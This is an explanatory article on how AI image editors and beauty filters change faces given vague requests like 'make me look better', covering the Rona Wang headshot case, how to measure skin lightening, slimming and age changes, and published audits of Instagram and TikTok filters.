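# What an image model should do when asked to make a person look better

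## What is someone asking for when they say "make me look better"?

An instruction-guided editor is an AI model that takes a photo and a written request and returns a changed photo. *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a 2026 survey of the field by Zang, Jiang and colleagues, describes a shift away from manual tools such as Adobe Photoshop and the photo app Meitu, which could do much of the same work but only for people willing to learn them. Now a user can ask for a change in one sentence. Some users ask to look better, more professional or less tired without saying what that would involve. The editor then applies a notion of "better" that comes from its training and its developers' instructions, and the user finds out what that notion is by looking at the result.

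In July 2023 Rona Wang, an Asian American student at MIT, uploaded a selfie to an image tool called Playground AI. Inquirer Technology's *AI photo editor turns Asian into white woman* gives her request as "Give the girl from the original photo a professional LinkedIn profile photo." Adding a blazer or a plain background would have been a fair response. In *Colorless*, Wang (2024) recalls that the tool did neither. It lightened her skin and hair, gave her blue eyes and changed the shape of her nose, so that she appeared white. Her post of the two pictures drew six million views.

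The company's founder, Suhail Doshi, answered her within two hours. The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional.’* (2023) reports that he wrote that "the models aren't instructable like that" and would "pick any generic thing based on the prompt." He added that the tool could not preserve the identity of a face while restyling it. When the newspaper sent him questions, he asked in reply whether someone who rolls a die once and gets a 1 should conclude that it will always land on 1.

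Doshi is right that one picture cannot establish a rate, and Wang herself acknowledged that hers might have been a blip. Researchers have since tested many faces over many runs to measure how often editors do this. But a die can only land on one of its own numbers, so Doshi's analogy implies that a white woman's face was among the possible results of a request that didn't mention race, skin or eyes.

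Other people told Wang that she had written the prompt badly. To write a better one, she would have had to ask for a professional photo and add that her skin, hair, eyes and nose should stay as they were. Hardly anyone adds that, because hardly anyone expects to need to. *Making Implicit Preservation Intent Explicit in Conversational Image Editing* (2026) starts from the observation that people say what they want changed but not what they want kept.

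### Three levels of edit

*Editor's Choice* (Ventura, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) calls a request abstract unless most observers would pick out the same things in the photo to edit and expect the same change to each. "Turn the toy green" meets both conditions, but "Make the dog look like it just returned from a long rainy trip" meets neither, since wet fur, a bathtub and an umbrella are all reasonable edits. The paper measures how much the editor has to guess by the size of K(p | I), the set of visibly different edits that satisfy a request p given a photo I. That size is about one for the green toy and very large for "make me look better."

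The edits the request could mean depend on the photo as well as the words. Brightening is one of them when the photo is dim. A well-lit studio portrait doesn't need brightening, so most of the remaining possibilities are changes to the person.

For requests about people, it helps to sort the set into three levels.

- **Edits to the photograph** change the light, colour, sharpness, crop or background and leave the person's features as they are. Correcting distortion belongs here too. A phone held at arm's length enlarges whatever is closest to it, which is usually the nose.
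- **Edits to passing features** change things that could well be gone next week, such as a spot, a stray hair or tired eyes.
- **Edits to lasting features** change skin colour, bone structure, weight, apparent age or scars.

The levels differ in the judgement each edit implies. Brightening a dim picture implies that the lighting was poor. Removing a spot implies that the face had a blemish, though its owner would probably agree. Narrowing a nose implies that the person's nose is the wrong shape.

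Researchers who classify edits usually separate changes to the photograph from changes to the person, but don't divide the changes to the person any further. Zang and colleagues list changes of tone and the repair of blurred or noisy pictures separately from portrait enhancement, which covers smoother skin, whiter teeth, makeup and adjusted facial contours. They call portrait enhancement "inherently subjective" because standards of beauty differ between people and cultures, and they warn that it is especially prone to over-editing, which means changing things the request did not mention. *Unlocking the Potential of Image Editing via Concept Scaling and Dense Supervision* (2026) uses a list of edits to build training data. Under the heading "Beauty Makeup", the list puts acne removal and eye brightening in the same column as "Small Face", "Cheekbone Reduction", "Slim Nose" and "Philtrum Shortening"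 (the philtrum is the groove between nose and upper lip), although makeup cannot reduce a person's cheekbones.

The borders between the levels are not always sharp. Raising the exposure of a dim photo lightens the skin along with everything else. Skin lightening here means making the skin lighter than the change in exposure alone would make it. Correcting the distortion of a close-up lens makes the nose smaller and brings the picture closer to the face other people see. Facial slimming, which narrows the jaw, cheeks or nose relative to the rest of the face, can also make the nose smaller, but it makes the picture less like that face.

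Telling passing features from lasting ones is harder, because a single photo often doesn't show the difference. Dark circles under the eyes may come from one bad night or date from childhood. A small brown mark may be a blemish or a mole that the person's family would notice was gone. An editor that tries to remove only passing features will sometimes remove a lasting one.

### How an instruction-guided editor works

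This matters mainly because most current editors don't limit their changes to the part of the picture the user asked about. Some early systems came close to doing so by using a mask, an outline of the region to edit, and leaving the rest alone.

The Chinese company StepFun published the design of one such editor in *Step1X-Edit* (2025). The editor has three parts. A language model that can also process images converts the request and the photo together into a long series of numbers that represent the desired change. A small connecting module condenses those numbers and passes them to a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. The generator also receives a compressed version of the original photo alongside the noise.

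The generator therefore uses the original photo as a reference and draws the whole picture again, including the person's likeness and the parts that nobody wanted changed. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind another openly available editor, notes on its model page that most of the pixels in an edited image can differ from the input even where the character still looks the same. The copy is usually good, but nothing in this design prevents the nose from changing when the request is about the background, and people notice small errors most in faces. Developers know about the problem, and Qwen lists reduced "image drift" and better character consistency among the improvements in a later version of its editor. The technical name for this goal is identity preservation, the degree to which the edited person is still recognisably the same person with the same lasting features.

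In many systems, a language model rewrites the request in more detail before any drawing starts. The current version of OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, describes a conversational model (GPT-6 Astra in the examples) that calls a separate image model (one of the GPT Image 2.5 series) as a tool. The documentation for the preceding generation, which has the same title, explains that the conversational model automatically revises the user's prompt "for improved performance". In its example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the revised version adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is warm and heartwarming.

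The user hadn't asked for a cute otter, but the addition is harmless and probably welcome. In a request for a portrait, the same kind of rewriting could turn "better" into "fresh, glowing skin" before the image model had drawn anything. Software developers can read OpenAI's revised prompt in a field that comes back with the picture, but they decide whether their users see it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a page about the older image model DALL-E 3, already warned customers that they could not switch the rewriting off, and that one prompt might lead to many different images.

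Qwen's rewriting rules are public in the code of a demo on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. When a request is vague, the language model is supposed to make a reasonable inference and supply the missing details. In one example, "Add an animal" becomes a light-grey cat sitting in the bottom-right corner and facing the camera. For pictures of people, the rules also require keeping the person's ethnicity, gender, age, hairstyle, expression and outfit consistent.

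That rule is sensible and addresses what happened to Wang, but its list ends in "etc." and does not name weight, scars or the shape of the nose. It governs only the wording of the request, and the generator that draws the picture may still not follow it exactly. The rules also give the language model no way to ask the user a question, since the only output they allow is a rewritten instruction. The demo shows the finished picture without the rewritten request, so a user who typed "make me look better" would not learn how the system had reworded that.

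Research systems have similar habits. *EditThinker*, *EditThinker* (2025) in full citation, checks each result against the request and tries again if it falls short.

 

Its instructions for the second attempt are to add specific descriptors if the request was vague, and to ask explicitly for important details to be preserved if the first attempt lost them. *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026), a training dataset, goes further and tells the model that writes its example requests to prefer "soften facial skin texture" to "make the person look nicer", which turns a vague request into a precise one about skin.

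Ventura and colleagues tested 11 leading image editing models on 470 abstract requests covering many kinds of scene. The closed commercial models handled abstract intent well but often over-edited, while the open ones often changed too little. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) reports an extreme case of changing too little, from a trial of its own editor on a handful of unclear requests. Given "look better", the editor made no visible change. This result rests on a few samples, but it shows that a vague request does not always lead to a makeover.

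### Filters and retouchers

The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, files the Wang case under a title that begins "AI Photo Filter". The label is understandable but slightly wrong, because a beauty filter works differently from an instruction-guided editor. A beauty filter is a preset effect, usually in a phone or social media app, that alters a face to make it more attractive. Someone who dislikes the slimmer jaw it gives them can pick another filter, and a researcher can run the same filter over a thousand faces and describe what it does. Its standard of beauty may be a bad one, but it stays the same. With an instruction-guided editor, the result depends on the wording, the photo, any rewriting and the random noise that the generator starts from, so a woman who sends the same selfie twice can get two different faces.

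Human retouchers also work from written requests, often vague ones. *A Benchmark and Baseline for Language-Driven Image Editing* (2020) draws on two websites, Zhopped and a Reddit forum, where amateur photographers post pictures with requests and Photoshop experts reply with edited versions. An expert who reads "make me look better" there can ask whether the problem is the lighting or the skin. Experts don't always ask, and the paper reports that the finished edits sometimes matched the requests poorly. But a retoucher who sets out to fix the lighting does not redraw the nose by accident.

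### One selfie, four answers

Suppose a 52-year-old woman with brown skin uploads a phone selfie taken in a dim room and writes only "make me look better". Here are four pictures she might get back.

1. **A better photograph.** The editor raises the exposure, removes the yellow cast of the lamp and corrects the distortion of the close-up lens. Her face is as it was. This is the right answer if she was unhappy with the picture and had no complaint about herself.
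2. **A good day.** The editor also tidies some stray hair, removes a spot on her chin and lightens the shadows under her eyes. This suits her if she wants to look rested, and if the spot and the shadows really are temporary.
3. **A younger woman.** The lines around her eyes and mouth are gone, her grey hair is dark and her jaw is firmer. The name for this is age smoothing. It is right only if she counts looking 52 among the things she wants fixed.
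4. **A different face.** Her skin is several shades lighter than the new exposure explains, and her nose and jaw are narrower. This would suit her only if she wanted to look less like herself, and perhaps less like her relatives.

Each of these fits the request as she typed it. *Making Implicit Preservation Intent Explicit in Conversational Image Editing* uses several automatic evaluators, one of which is instructed to judge only whether an edit follows the instruction and to leave preservation to a separate check. That evaluator could reasonably pass all four.

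The model can't tell what she wants from the selfie either. The photo shows roughly how old she is and, given the light, roughly what her skin colour is. It doesn't show how she feels about her grey hair or what the picture is for, which might be a dating profile, a passport-style work badge or a message to her sister. Some women of 52 would be delighted with the younger version and others would be insulted, yet both can send identical photos and requests.

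Because the room is dim in the original, any competent edit will make her skin look lighter on the screen. If the editor has lightened her skin as well as the room, she may think that only the lighting has improved, because she has no well-lit version to compare it with.

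## How can a change to a face be measured?

The woman with the dim selfie can't tell by eye whether the editor brightened the room or lightened her skin, but someone with both the original and edited files can calculate a reasonably good answer. Similar but cruder methods exist for measuring a slimmer jaw or a younger face.

### Skin colour

Digital photos store colour as amounts of red, green and blue, which correspond poorly to what people see. Researchers therefore convert the pixels to CIELAB, a colour system from 1976 that describes each colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Skin is reddish and yellowish, so its a* and b* are normally positive.

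Suppose the skin of the woman's face averages L* 45 and b* 18 in her selfie, and L* 54 and b* 16 in the edited picture. (These and all her other readings below are invented numbers.) Her skin is now 9 points lighter and slightly less yellow. Skin researchers often combine the two values into one, the individual typology angle or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The last factor converts the result to degrees, and a higher angle means lighter skin. Before the edit, −5 divided by 18 gives an angle of about −15.5°. After it, 4 divided by 16 gives about 14.0°. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of the clip-on devices that measure oxygen in the blood, uses the customary bands:

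| Band | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | 55° or more |
| Light | 41° to 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° |
| Tan | 10° to 28° |
| Brown | −30° to 10° |
| Dark | below −30° |

The edit has moved her from brown to tan. That is easy to report but slightly misleading, because the bands differ in width. Someone at −29° could gain 38 degrees and still count as brown, while someone at 9° would count as tan after gaining one. An audit should give the angles as well as the bands.

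In the oximeter study, researchers measured skin colour with a handheld instrument on the back of each patient's hand. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) distinguishes true skin colour from apparent skin colour, which is the colour in the picture, including the effects of lighting and the camera. An audit of edited photos can measure only apparent colour.

Thong and colleagues also argue that a scale from light to dark is not enough. Cosmetic scientists developed ITA to describe how Caucasian skin tans, and its formula leaves out a*. Two people can have equally light skin that is redder in one and yellower in the other. With age, Asian skin tends to become darker and yellower, while Caucasian skin tends to become darker and redder. They therefore add the hue angle, h* = arctan(b*/a*), which is 0° for pure red and 90° for pure yellow. They pair it with L* instead of ITA because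 ITA also contains b* and would partly measure the same thing.

Hue matters for retouching because many retouchers remove redness. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* attributes redness of the skin mainly to haemoglobin, so a flush raises a*. If the woman's a* fell from 14 to 10, her hue angle would rise from about 52° to 58°, but removing the flush would not affect her ITA. A change of hue can also alter the expression a face appears to have, at least to software. When Thong and colleagues made faces redder, Microsoft's Azure service classified more unsmiling people as smiling, and its accuracy on unsmiling faces fell from 81% to 70%.

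### Separating the skin from the light

Some of those 9 points may come from a change in exposure rather than from skin lightening. An auditor can estimate that share by measuring something the editor had no reason to alter, such as a patch of wall behind the woman. If the wall's L* rose by 3 points, the other 6 count as skin lightening.

Subtracting the 3 points from her edited reading gives L* 51 and an ITA of about 3.6°, which is still in the brown band. So the editor did lighten her skin, but she reached the tan band only because the exposure was also brighter. An audit that counted band changes without this correction would have overstated how much the editor lightened her skin.

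The subtraction is rough because the same increase in exposure adds more points to a pale surface than to a dark one, since L* follows approximately the cube root of the amount of light. If the patch was a white wall at L* 85, its rise of 3 corresponds to a rise of less than 2 on her skin, which leaves more than 7 points of lightening. Auditors who use white walls without allowing for this will understate skin lightening, especially for the darkest skin. A reference about as light as the skin avoids the problem.

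The background test doesn't work for some edits. An editor that makes a professional headshot will often replace the background, which leaves no wall to compare. An editor can also lighten the shadows on the face alone, as a photographer does with a reflector. The test would count that as skin lightening, although it is arguably an edit to the photograph rather than to the face.

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made more elaborate use of the background to audit portraits that AI models had generated from scratch. The audit treated the brightest background pixels as white and corrected the colours to match. Software then placed 468 reference points on each face so that the measurement could leave out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. The measurement still included makeup, and Balestrio suspects that the blusher on many of the generated women is partly why their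 skin measured darker than the men's.

In *True to Tone?*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) took skin colours from 827 portraits, applied them to digital characters and compared the results with the originals. The colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin. They also describe a known tendency of standard colour sampling to mistake dark skin for lighter skin in poor light. An image model with the same tendency would lighten a brown-skinned woman's skin when correcting the lighting in a photo of her in a dim room.

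### What the Monk scale is for

CIELAB describes pixels, but people treat each other according to the skin tone they perceive. The Monk Skin Tone scale, by the Harvard researcher Ellis Monk, records that perception. It has ten colour samples from light to dark, and an annotator picks the one closest to the person in the photo. The annotator can also allow for a dark room, which would make an average of the pixels darker. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, prefer the Monk scale to the older six-point Fitzpatrick scale. A dermatologist devised the Fitzpatrick scale to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and critics consider it skewed towards lighter skin.

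People make those allowances imperfectly. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) note in *Skin Tone in the Wild* that strong light can make someone at tone 10 look like tone 3. When their annotators labeled a sample of 1,000 people, they chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, though they came within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Where annotators live may matter too. Schumann and colleagues asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to label the same pictures. The two groups differed significantly on three images. In the two described in detail, the photographers in India tended to choose tones 3 to 5 and those in the United States tones 5 to 7. With ten photographers this is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to recruit all annotators in one place.

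Software can now do the labelling, with mixed results. On ordinary photos, Matias and colleagues found that one existing tool chose the right tone 12% of the time, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. General-purpose models do better. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on photos whose labels Monk had approved. The model was off by 0.93 tones on average, compared with 1.46 for 60 human volunteers.

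A shift of one tone in a single portrait is within the margin of error. The same shift across several hundred before-and-after pairs would be strong evidence of a real change, provided the labelling errors aren't all in the same direction.

### Face shape and apparent age

An auditor can also use landmarks to measure shape. The width of the jaw divided by the width of the cheekbones is a ratio that stays the same when the editor crops or enlarges the picture. If the woman's jaw is 300 pixels wide and her cheekbones 360, the ratio is 0.83. If the jaw shrinks to 282 pixels and the cheekbones don't change, the ratio falls to 0.78, and her jaw is 6% narrower relative to her cheekbones.

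One ratio, such as jaw width to cheekbone width, is not enough, because an editor that narrows both by the same proportion leaves it unchanged. Comparing the width of the face with its height would detect that change. A harder problem is that ratios also change when a person turns her head or when an editor corrects the distortion of a close-up lens.

The practical remedy is to measure several unedited photos of the same person first. Their ratios will vary a little with pose and camera, and changes within that range should not count as slimming. The range is worth measuring separately for people of different skin tones, ages and face shapes, because the software may place landmarks less steadily on some faces than on others.

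An auditor can measure a change in apparent age by running the same age estimator on both pictures and subtracting one estimate from the other. If the woman's estimated age falls from 51 to 43, the edit has made her look eight years younger.

Age estimators have improved a good deal. In a 2014 test by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate algorithm had an average error of 4.3 years. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in a much more recent NIST test, the best result for South Asian women was an average error of 2.5 years. Progress has been uneven across groups. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that another company, Innovatrics, got its error for East African men and women below 3.5 years in another update of that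 test. Because these are different companies' algorithms, the two figures don't show how large the gap between groups is within either one. NIST publishes separate results for each algorithm on pages such as *daon 001*, which lists accuracy by age, sex, race and region of birth.

NIST also scores these systems against people's real ages, while an audit of edited portraits is concerned with how old people look. If a 52-year-old woman looks 45 to nearly everyone, an estimate of 45 is correct for the audit, even though NIST would count it as a seven-year error.

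Subtracting removes some of the error. If an estimator always judges this woman to be three years too young, it will do so in both pictures, and the mistake will cancel out. The error won't cancel if the estimator responds to something else that the editor changed. When Thong and colleagues lightened the skin in a set of portraits, the accuracy of Amazon's gender classifier on men fell from 94.8% to 90.7%. An age estimator could have a similar weakness. Auditors can check by running it on copies of a photo that differ only in skin colour.

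### Is it still the same person?

To measure identity preservation, auditors usually borrow a face-recognition network. The network turns a face into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a direction in space. Two pictures of one person should point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

A · B means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

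An edited face can score highly even with much lighter skin or far fewer wrinkles. Developers train face-recognition networks to match a person across photos from different years, in sunlight and indoors, with and without makeup. This training makes the score depend as little as possible on lighting, complexion and signs of age. A perfect network would give the top score to a version of the woman who was ten years younger and several shades paler, since she would still be the same woman. A high score is therefore good evidence that other people would recognise her, but it doesn't reliably show that the editor left her face alone.

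The networks are also more accurate for some people than for others. Thong and colleagues tested ArcFace, a widely used network, on 1,000 pairs of photos. It was right about 95.5% of the time for lighter skin and 94.4% for darker skin. Within darker skin, accuracy was 96.8% for yellower tones and 92.6% for redder ones, a difference that a scale from light to dark would have hidden. Some of these groups contain few photos, so the exact gaps may not be reliable.

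### Can a model do the judging?

All this measuring is laborious, and many developers now hand the work to a model judge, a vision-language model that scores edited images in place of human raters. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, checked how well such judges agree with people. Human experts looked at pairs of edits of the same photo and chose the one that better preserved what the instruction had not asked to change. The model judges then made the same choice. One of the 23 editing tasks in the benchmark is "portrait beautification", and on that task the judges agreed with the experts as follows, first on an older set of pairs and then on a new one that the team built itself:

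| Model judge | Older set (EditReward-Bench) | New set (VCReward-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.7% | 71.0% |
| PVC-Judge | 89.7% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.3% | 76.2% |

The team made PVC-Judge by giving Qwen3-VL-8B extra training for this job. The extra training did not help on the new portraits. The new set contains only pairs in which the experts saw a clear winner, so agreement on closer calls is probably lower.

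The judges were answering the wrong question, though 81% would otherwise be respectable. Their instructions are to identify the area the request was meant to change, ignore it, and compare everything else with the original. When the request is "make me look better", the area to ignore is the woman. A judge that followed these instructions would check the wall, the lamp and perhaps her blouse, but would have no reason to mark down an edit for lightening her skin.

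Separate instructions for judging visual quality do list "plastic-like skin" as a defect. But that judge receives only the two edited pictures, not the original, so it cannot detect whether either edit lightened or smoothed the skin.

Jiang and colleagues used ArcFace similarity to build the training data for PVC-Judge. For portrait beautification, they combined it with measures of hair, body and background, but not of skin colour or apparent age. In their ranking of 16 editors, GLM-Image had the highest rating for preservation and the lowest for following instructions, which shows that an editor can score well on preservation by doing very little.

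Better instructions could fix part of this. Researchers could give the judge both pictures and ask a direct question, such as whether the skin is lighter than the change in lighting explains. They would then have to compare its answers with people's again, because high agreement on the present question would not show that the judge answers the new one well.

Even perfect tools would not measure whether the woman wanted the change, and benchmark auditors often have nobody to ask. Jiang and colleagues collected real requests from sites such as Reddit and X, but to protect privacy they replaced the users' photos with other pictures, mostly public ones from the internet. The person in the test photo therefore did not make the request, and the auditor has to judge whether a change was unwanted.

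## What do beauty filters change in a face?

Beauty filters are easier to audit than instruction-guided editors because they are preset. Several teams have tested the common criticism that filters make people look lighter-skinned, slimmer and younger, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these changes than for others.

### From a whitening button to generated faces

In October 2008 the Chinese company Meitu released Meitu Xiuxiu, a photo editor that could whiten skin with one tap. The essay *Facial AI* describes the software as rule-based, meaning programmers wrote each effect into it. Meitu later released an app that could also slim faces, narrow jaws and enlarge eyes. Those effects worked better with machine learning, where the software learns the change from example pictures. Developers can't look up what a learned effect does to a cheekbone, as they can with a written rule, so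 they have to look at the results.

By the late 2010s, one look had become so common among Chinese livestreamers that it had a name, *wanghonglian* ("internet celebrity face"). Meitu's chief executive, Wu Xinhong, admitted in 2021 that the company's products had "unified everyone's aesthetics" around it. He added that Meitu was now helping people see that their own beauty was unique.

Most live video filters from Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok find the eyes, nose and mouth in each frame, then reshape them and add makeup. TikTok's Bold Glamour, released in early 2023, seems to generate a new version of the whole face instead. TikTok has not revealed how it works, but experts suspect it uses a generative adversarial network, a model trained to make pictures that a second model cannot tell from real ones (Petrova, 2025, *Researchers have decoded TikTok’s viral Bold Glamour filter*). Bold Glamour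 spread quickly. *Does the ‘Bold Glamour’ filter push unrealistic beauty standards?* (Allyn, 2023) describes a 28-year-old woman who tried the filter because she kept seeing other women react to it.

### Putting existing photos through Instagram

Most Instagram filters worked only on live video, so researchers couldn't upload a folder of portraits. Collecting strangers' filtered selfies would have been unethical and would not have shown what those people looked like before. *OpenFilter* (Riccio, Psomas and colleagues, 2022) instead ran Instagram on a computer that imitated an Android phone. A virtual webcam showed the app each portrait as if it were live video, and an automatic clicker applied the filter and saved the result. At four seconds per picture, applying one filter to FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces chosen for their diversity, takes about five days.

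The team used eight popular filters, all made by Instagram users, with names such as "Shiny Foxy", "Caramel Macchiato" and "Cute baby face". They applied each filter to an equal share of the photos, so the results are for the eight filters combined.

Researchers then used the filtered collection to test whether the filters made people look white to software. They chose 3,164 portraits taken from the front, about 450 from each of seven racial groups, and ran two race classifiers on them before and after filtering. They also ran the classifiers on blurred copies of the originals, because filters that smooth the skin remove detail, and a classifier might label more faces "White" when it has less detail.

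This is how often one of the classifiers, which is also called FairFace, labelled each group White:

| Group | Original | Blurred (stronger setting) | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 78.5% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 16.0% | 24.1% | 35.0% |
| Latino Hispanic | 8.2% | 14.4% | 34.1% |
| Indian | 0.9% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| East Asian | 0.2% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
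| Black | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The increases for Latino and Middle Eastern faces are large, and blurring explains only part of them. The other classifier, DeepFace, also labelled many more of these faces White after filtering. For Black and East Asian faces, the filters and the blur both had very little effect. The filters moved many faces into the White category, but from groups that the classifier already tended to confuse with it, so the result doesn't show that filters make everyone look white.

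### Bold Glamour and TikTok's own advice

TikTok advises people who design effects to include a variety of skin tones and facial features and to avoid "narrow and unattainable beauty ideals". It also tells them not to make users look thinner or imply that "women must wear makeup – or that men can't". *What TikTok Claims, what Bold Glamour Does* (Doh, Canali and Oliver, 2025) compared TikTok's claims about inclusivity with the effects of Bold Glamour and found that they did not match.

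In her doctoral thesis, *Faces in the Machine*, Doh measured how a beauty filter changes faces. She selected 208 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, 26 for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, based on how the people in the photos had identified themselves. She turned the portraits into videos and played them in front of a phone mounted on a ring light, first without the filter and then with it.

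The results fell into two types. Nearly all the women got eye makeup, fuller lips and blusher running diagonally along the cheekbones, while nearly all the men got vertical shading and a firmer jawline, with no makeup. TikTok doesn't say that the filter sorts people by gender, so Doh inferred this from the pictures. Still, a filter that puts makeup on women and not on men is hard to reconcile with the advice about makeup.

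The sorting went wrong most often for Black women. Eight of the 26 got the men's version, compared with five of the other 78 women. Many of the affected women had tied their hair back, so Doh used another app to make their hair look longer. This switched some of them to the women's version, but five of the eight Black women still got the men's. Hair length therefore can't be the whole explanation, and eight cases are too few to establish what else contributed.

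### Skin lightening

Whitening was one of the advertised functions of Meitu's early software. MIT Technology Review's *How digital beauty filters perpetuate colorism* cites a comparison by Amy Niu, who studies selfie editing and uses both TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. The same company makes both apps, and both have a "beautify" mode, but Douyin's lightens and smooths the skin more.

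User-made filters are now found mainly on TikTok, because Meta removed them from Instagram in 2025. Hurme (2026), in *Filtered femininity*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, examined 59 filters from TikTok's Beauty tab and lists brighter skin among the recurring changes. Hurme judged the filters by eye, from one account in one location, which shows that a careful user would notice the brightening but doesn't measure how strong it is.

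The evidence that Instagram and TikTok filters lighten skin is weaker than their reputation suggests. The Instagram experiment and Doh's both measured brightness as "value", the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue amounts. In skin, the largest is nearly always red, so a filter could make skin visibly paler by raising the green and blue without changing the value.

In the Instagram experiment, the researchers measured brightness only in the 5% of pixels that mattered most to each classifier's decision. These pixels were brighter after filtering. With FairFace, the increase was larger in faces that the classifier labelled "White" only after filtering than in faces it classified correctly both times (55 against 44). With DeepFace, the difference was not significant overall. The pixels measured before and after filtering overlapped by less than half, so part of the increase may come from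 comparing different parts of the face, such as a cheek in one picture with an eyebrow in the other. Doh considers the evidence that Instagram's filters brighten faces inconclusive.

Oddly, in her own test of Bold Glamour, the filter darkened men in all four racial groups, and the statistical evidence for this is strong. Among women, only the Black and White groups became lighter, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the filter had no effect.) She tested eight groups, so one such result would not be surprising even if the filter had no effect. On average, the men darkened about eight times as much as the women lightened. Both average changes are at most a few millionths of a unit, which may be far too small to see.

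Neither experiment used the background to correct for a change in exposure. Skin lightening is well documented in Chinese apps and likely in Instagram's popular filters, but the evidence for it in Bold Glamour is weak.

### Facial slimming

Lauren Miller, a researcher at Swinburne University in Australia, analysed 225 Instagram filters and found a template that smooths skin and "almost always plumps lips and shrinks noses", according to the university's summary, *New research finds Instagram promotes white appearances, cultural appropriation and plastic surgery*. Some of the filters had sliders that let users set the size of a feature. Miller worries that this lets people try on cosmetic surgery as if it were a game. Sliders also make filters harder to audit, because a test at one setting doesn't show what the filter does at others.

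Bold Glamour also narrows the nose, but its other changes don't look much like slimming. Petrova reports on a study by Toms, Fritsch and colleagues, who photographed ten women with and without the filter and used software to map nearly a thousand points on each face. The tip and base of the nose became narrower, while the jawline became wider and the forehead taller. The upper lip became 25% taller on average, and the lower lip 16%.

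Part of this could come from how the team took the photos. They used a smartphone without studio conditions, and if a woman was slightly closer to the phone in the second picture, her whole face would measure larger. But distance wouldn't explain a narrower nose or a 25% larger upper lip. The study also covered only ten women.

Doh describes the filter's effect on women's jaws as softening, which is compatible with widening because a jaw can become wider and still have a softer outline. Her figures come from a 3D face model fitted to one average face per group. They are good for ranking which features changed most (lips came first for both men and women) but can't show how much the effect varied from person to person.

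Narrower noses are a consistent finding in filtered faces, but whether the jaw also narrows depends on the filter. In *Facial Biometrics in the Social Media Era*, Mirabet-Herranz, Galdi and Dugelay used software to estimate body weight from photos with eight filters from Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. They suggest that the software assigned lower weights to faces with the Instagram filter "Thinner face", but the difference from unfiltered photos on Instagram was about 0.13 kg, and the software's typical error was more than 8 kg. The same reading of the numbers would mean that the other seven filters all made people look heavier. It would be safer to conclude that the software is no use for measuring how filters change apparent weight.

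### Age smoothing

Beauty filters smooth skin. Smoothing is part of Miller's template, and Hurme found it across TikTok's Beauty tab. Toms and colleagues observed that Bold Glamour made wrinkles, smile lines and hollows under the eyes fainter and removed darker patches of skin.

Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues also have indirect evidence that skin smoothing can remove colour variation too faint for people to see, as well as visible texture. Software can estimate a person's heart rate from video because each pulse of blood slightly changes the colour of the skin. On videos that had gone through Instagram without a filter, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was 0.53. It was almost the same, 0.51, with the "Thinner face" filter, which doesn't smooth the skin, but fell to 0.18 with "Relax! You Pretty!", which does.

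The available measurements only partly show whether beauty filters make people look younger. In one collection of portraits, mostly of celebrities, TikTok's "Spring glow" filter changed software's estimates of men's ages by an average of 5.6 years, but the published figure doesn't give the direction of the change. If the increases and decreases had balanced out, the average change could not have been larger than the standard deviation, which was 3.4 years. Most of the men's estimates must therefore have shifted in the same direction, presumably younger.

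Other clues suggest that filters make faces look younger. Three of the eight filters in the OpenFilter collection have "baby" in their names. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied one filter to 462 faces in *What is beautiful is still good*, and it raised attractiveness ratings more for middle-aged faces than for young ones. None of these audits measured grey hair or sagging, so the evidence that filters reduce signs of age is limited to skin.

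### Is "Eurocentric" the right word?

Many of these researchers call the standard built into filters Eurocentric or white. The race classifiers' results support that description for Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Swinburne's finding that many of the 225 filters lightened the eyes also supports it. In China, the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike describes the "internet celebrity face" as having a pointed chin, a high-bridged nose and "European double eyelids".

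Fuller lips fit the description less well. Filters almost always add them, and critics usually regard them as a feature borrowed from Black women. Miller found that an upturned "fox eye", which many people consider an appropriation of Asian features, had replaced the round eyes of earlier filters. Doh compared the shapes of her average faces and found that Bold Glamour moved the faces of White, Latina and Asian women closer to those of unfiltered Black women than to any other group. The faces of White and Asian men moved closest to those of Latino men.

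Doh and Miller both argue that filters borrow selected features from other groups while keeping whiteness, above all light skin, as the ideal. This is a reasonable account of the Instagram filters, but it is less convincing for Bold Glamour, because the shape comparison left out skin colour and there is only slight separate evidence that the filter lightens skin.

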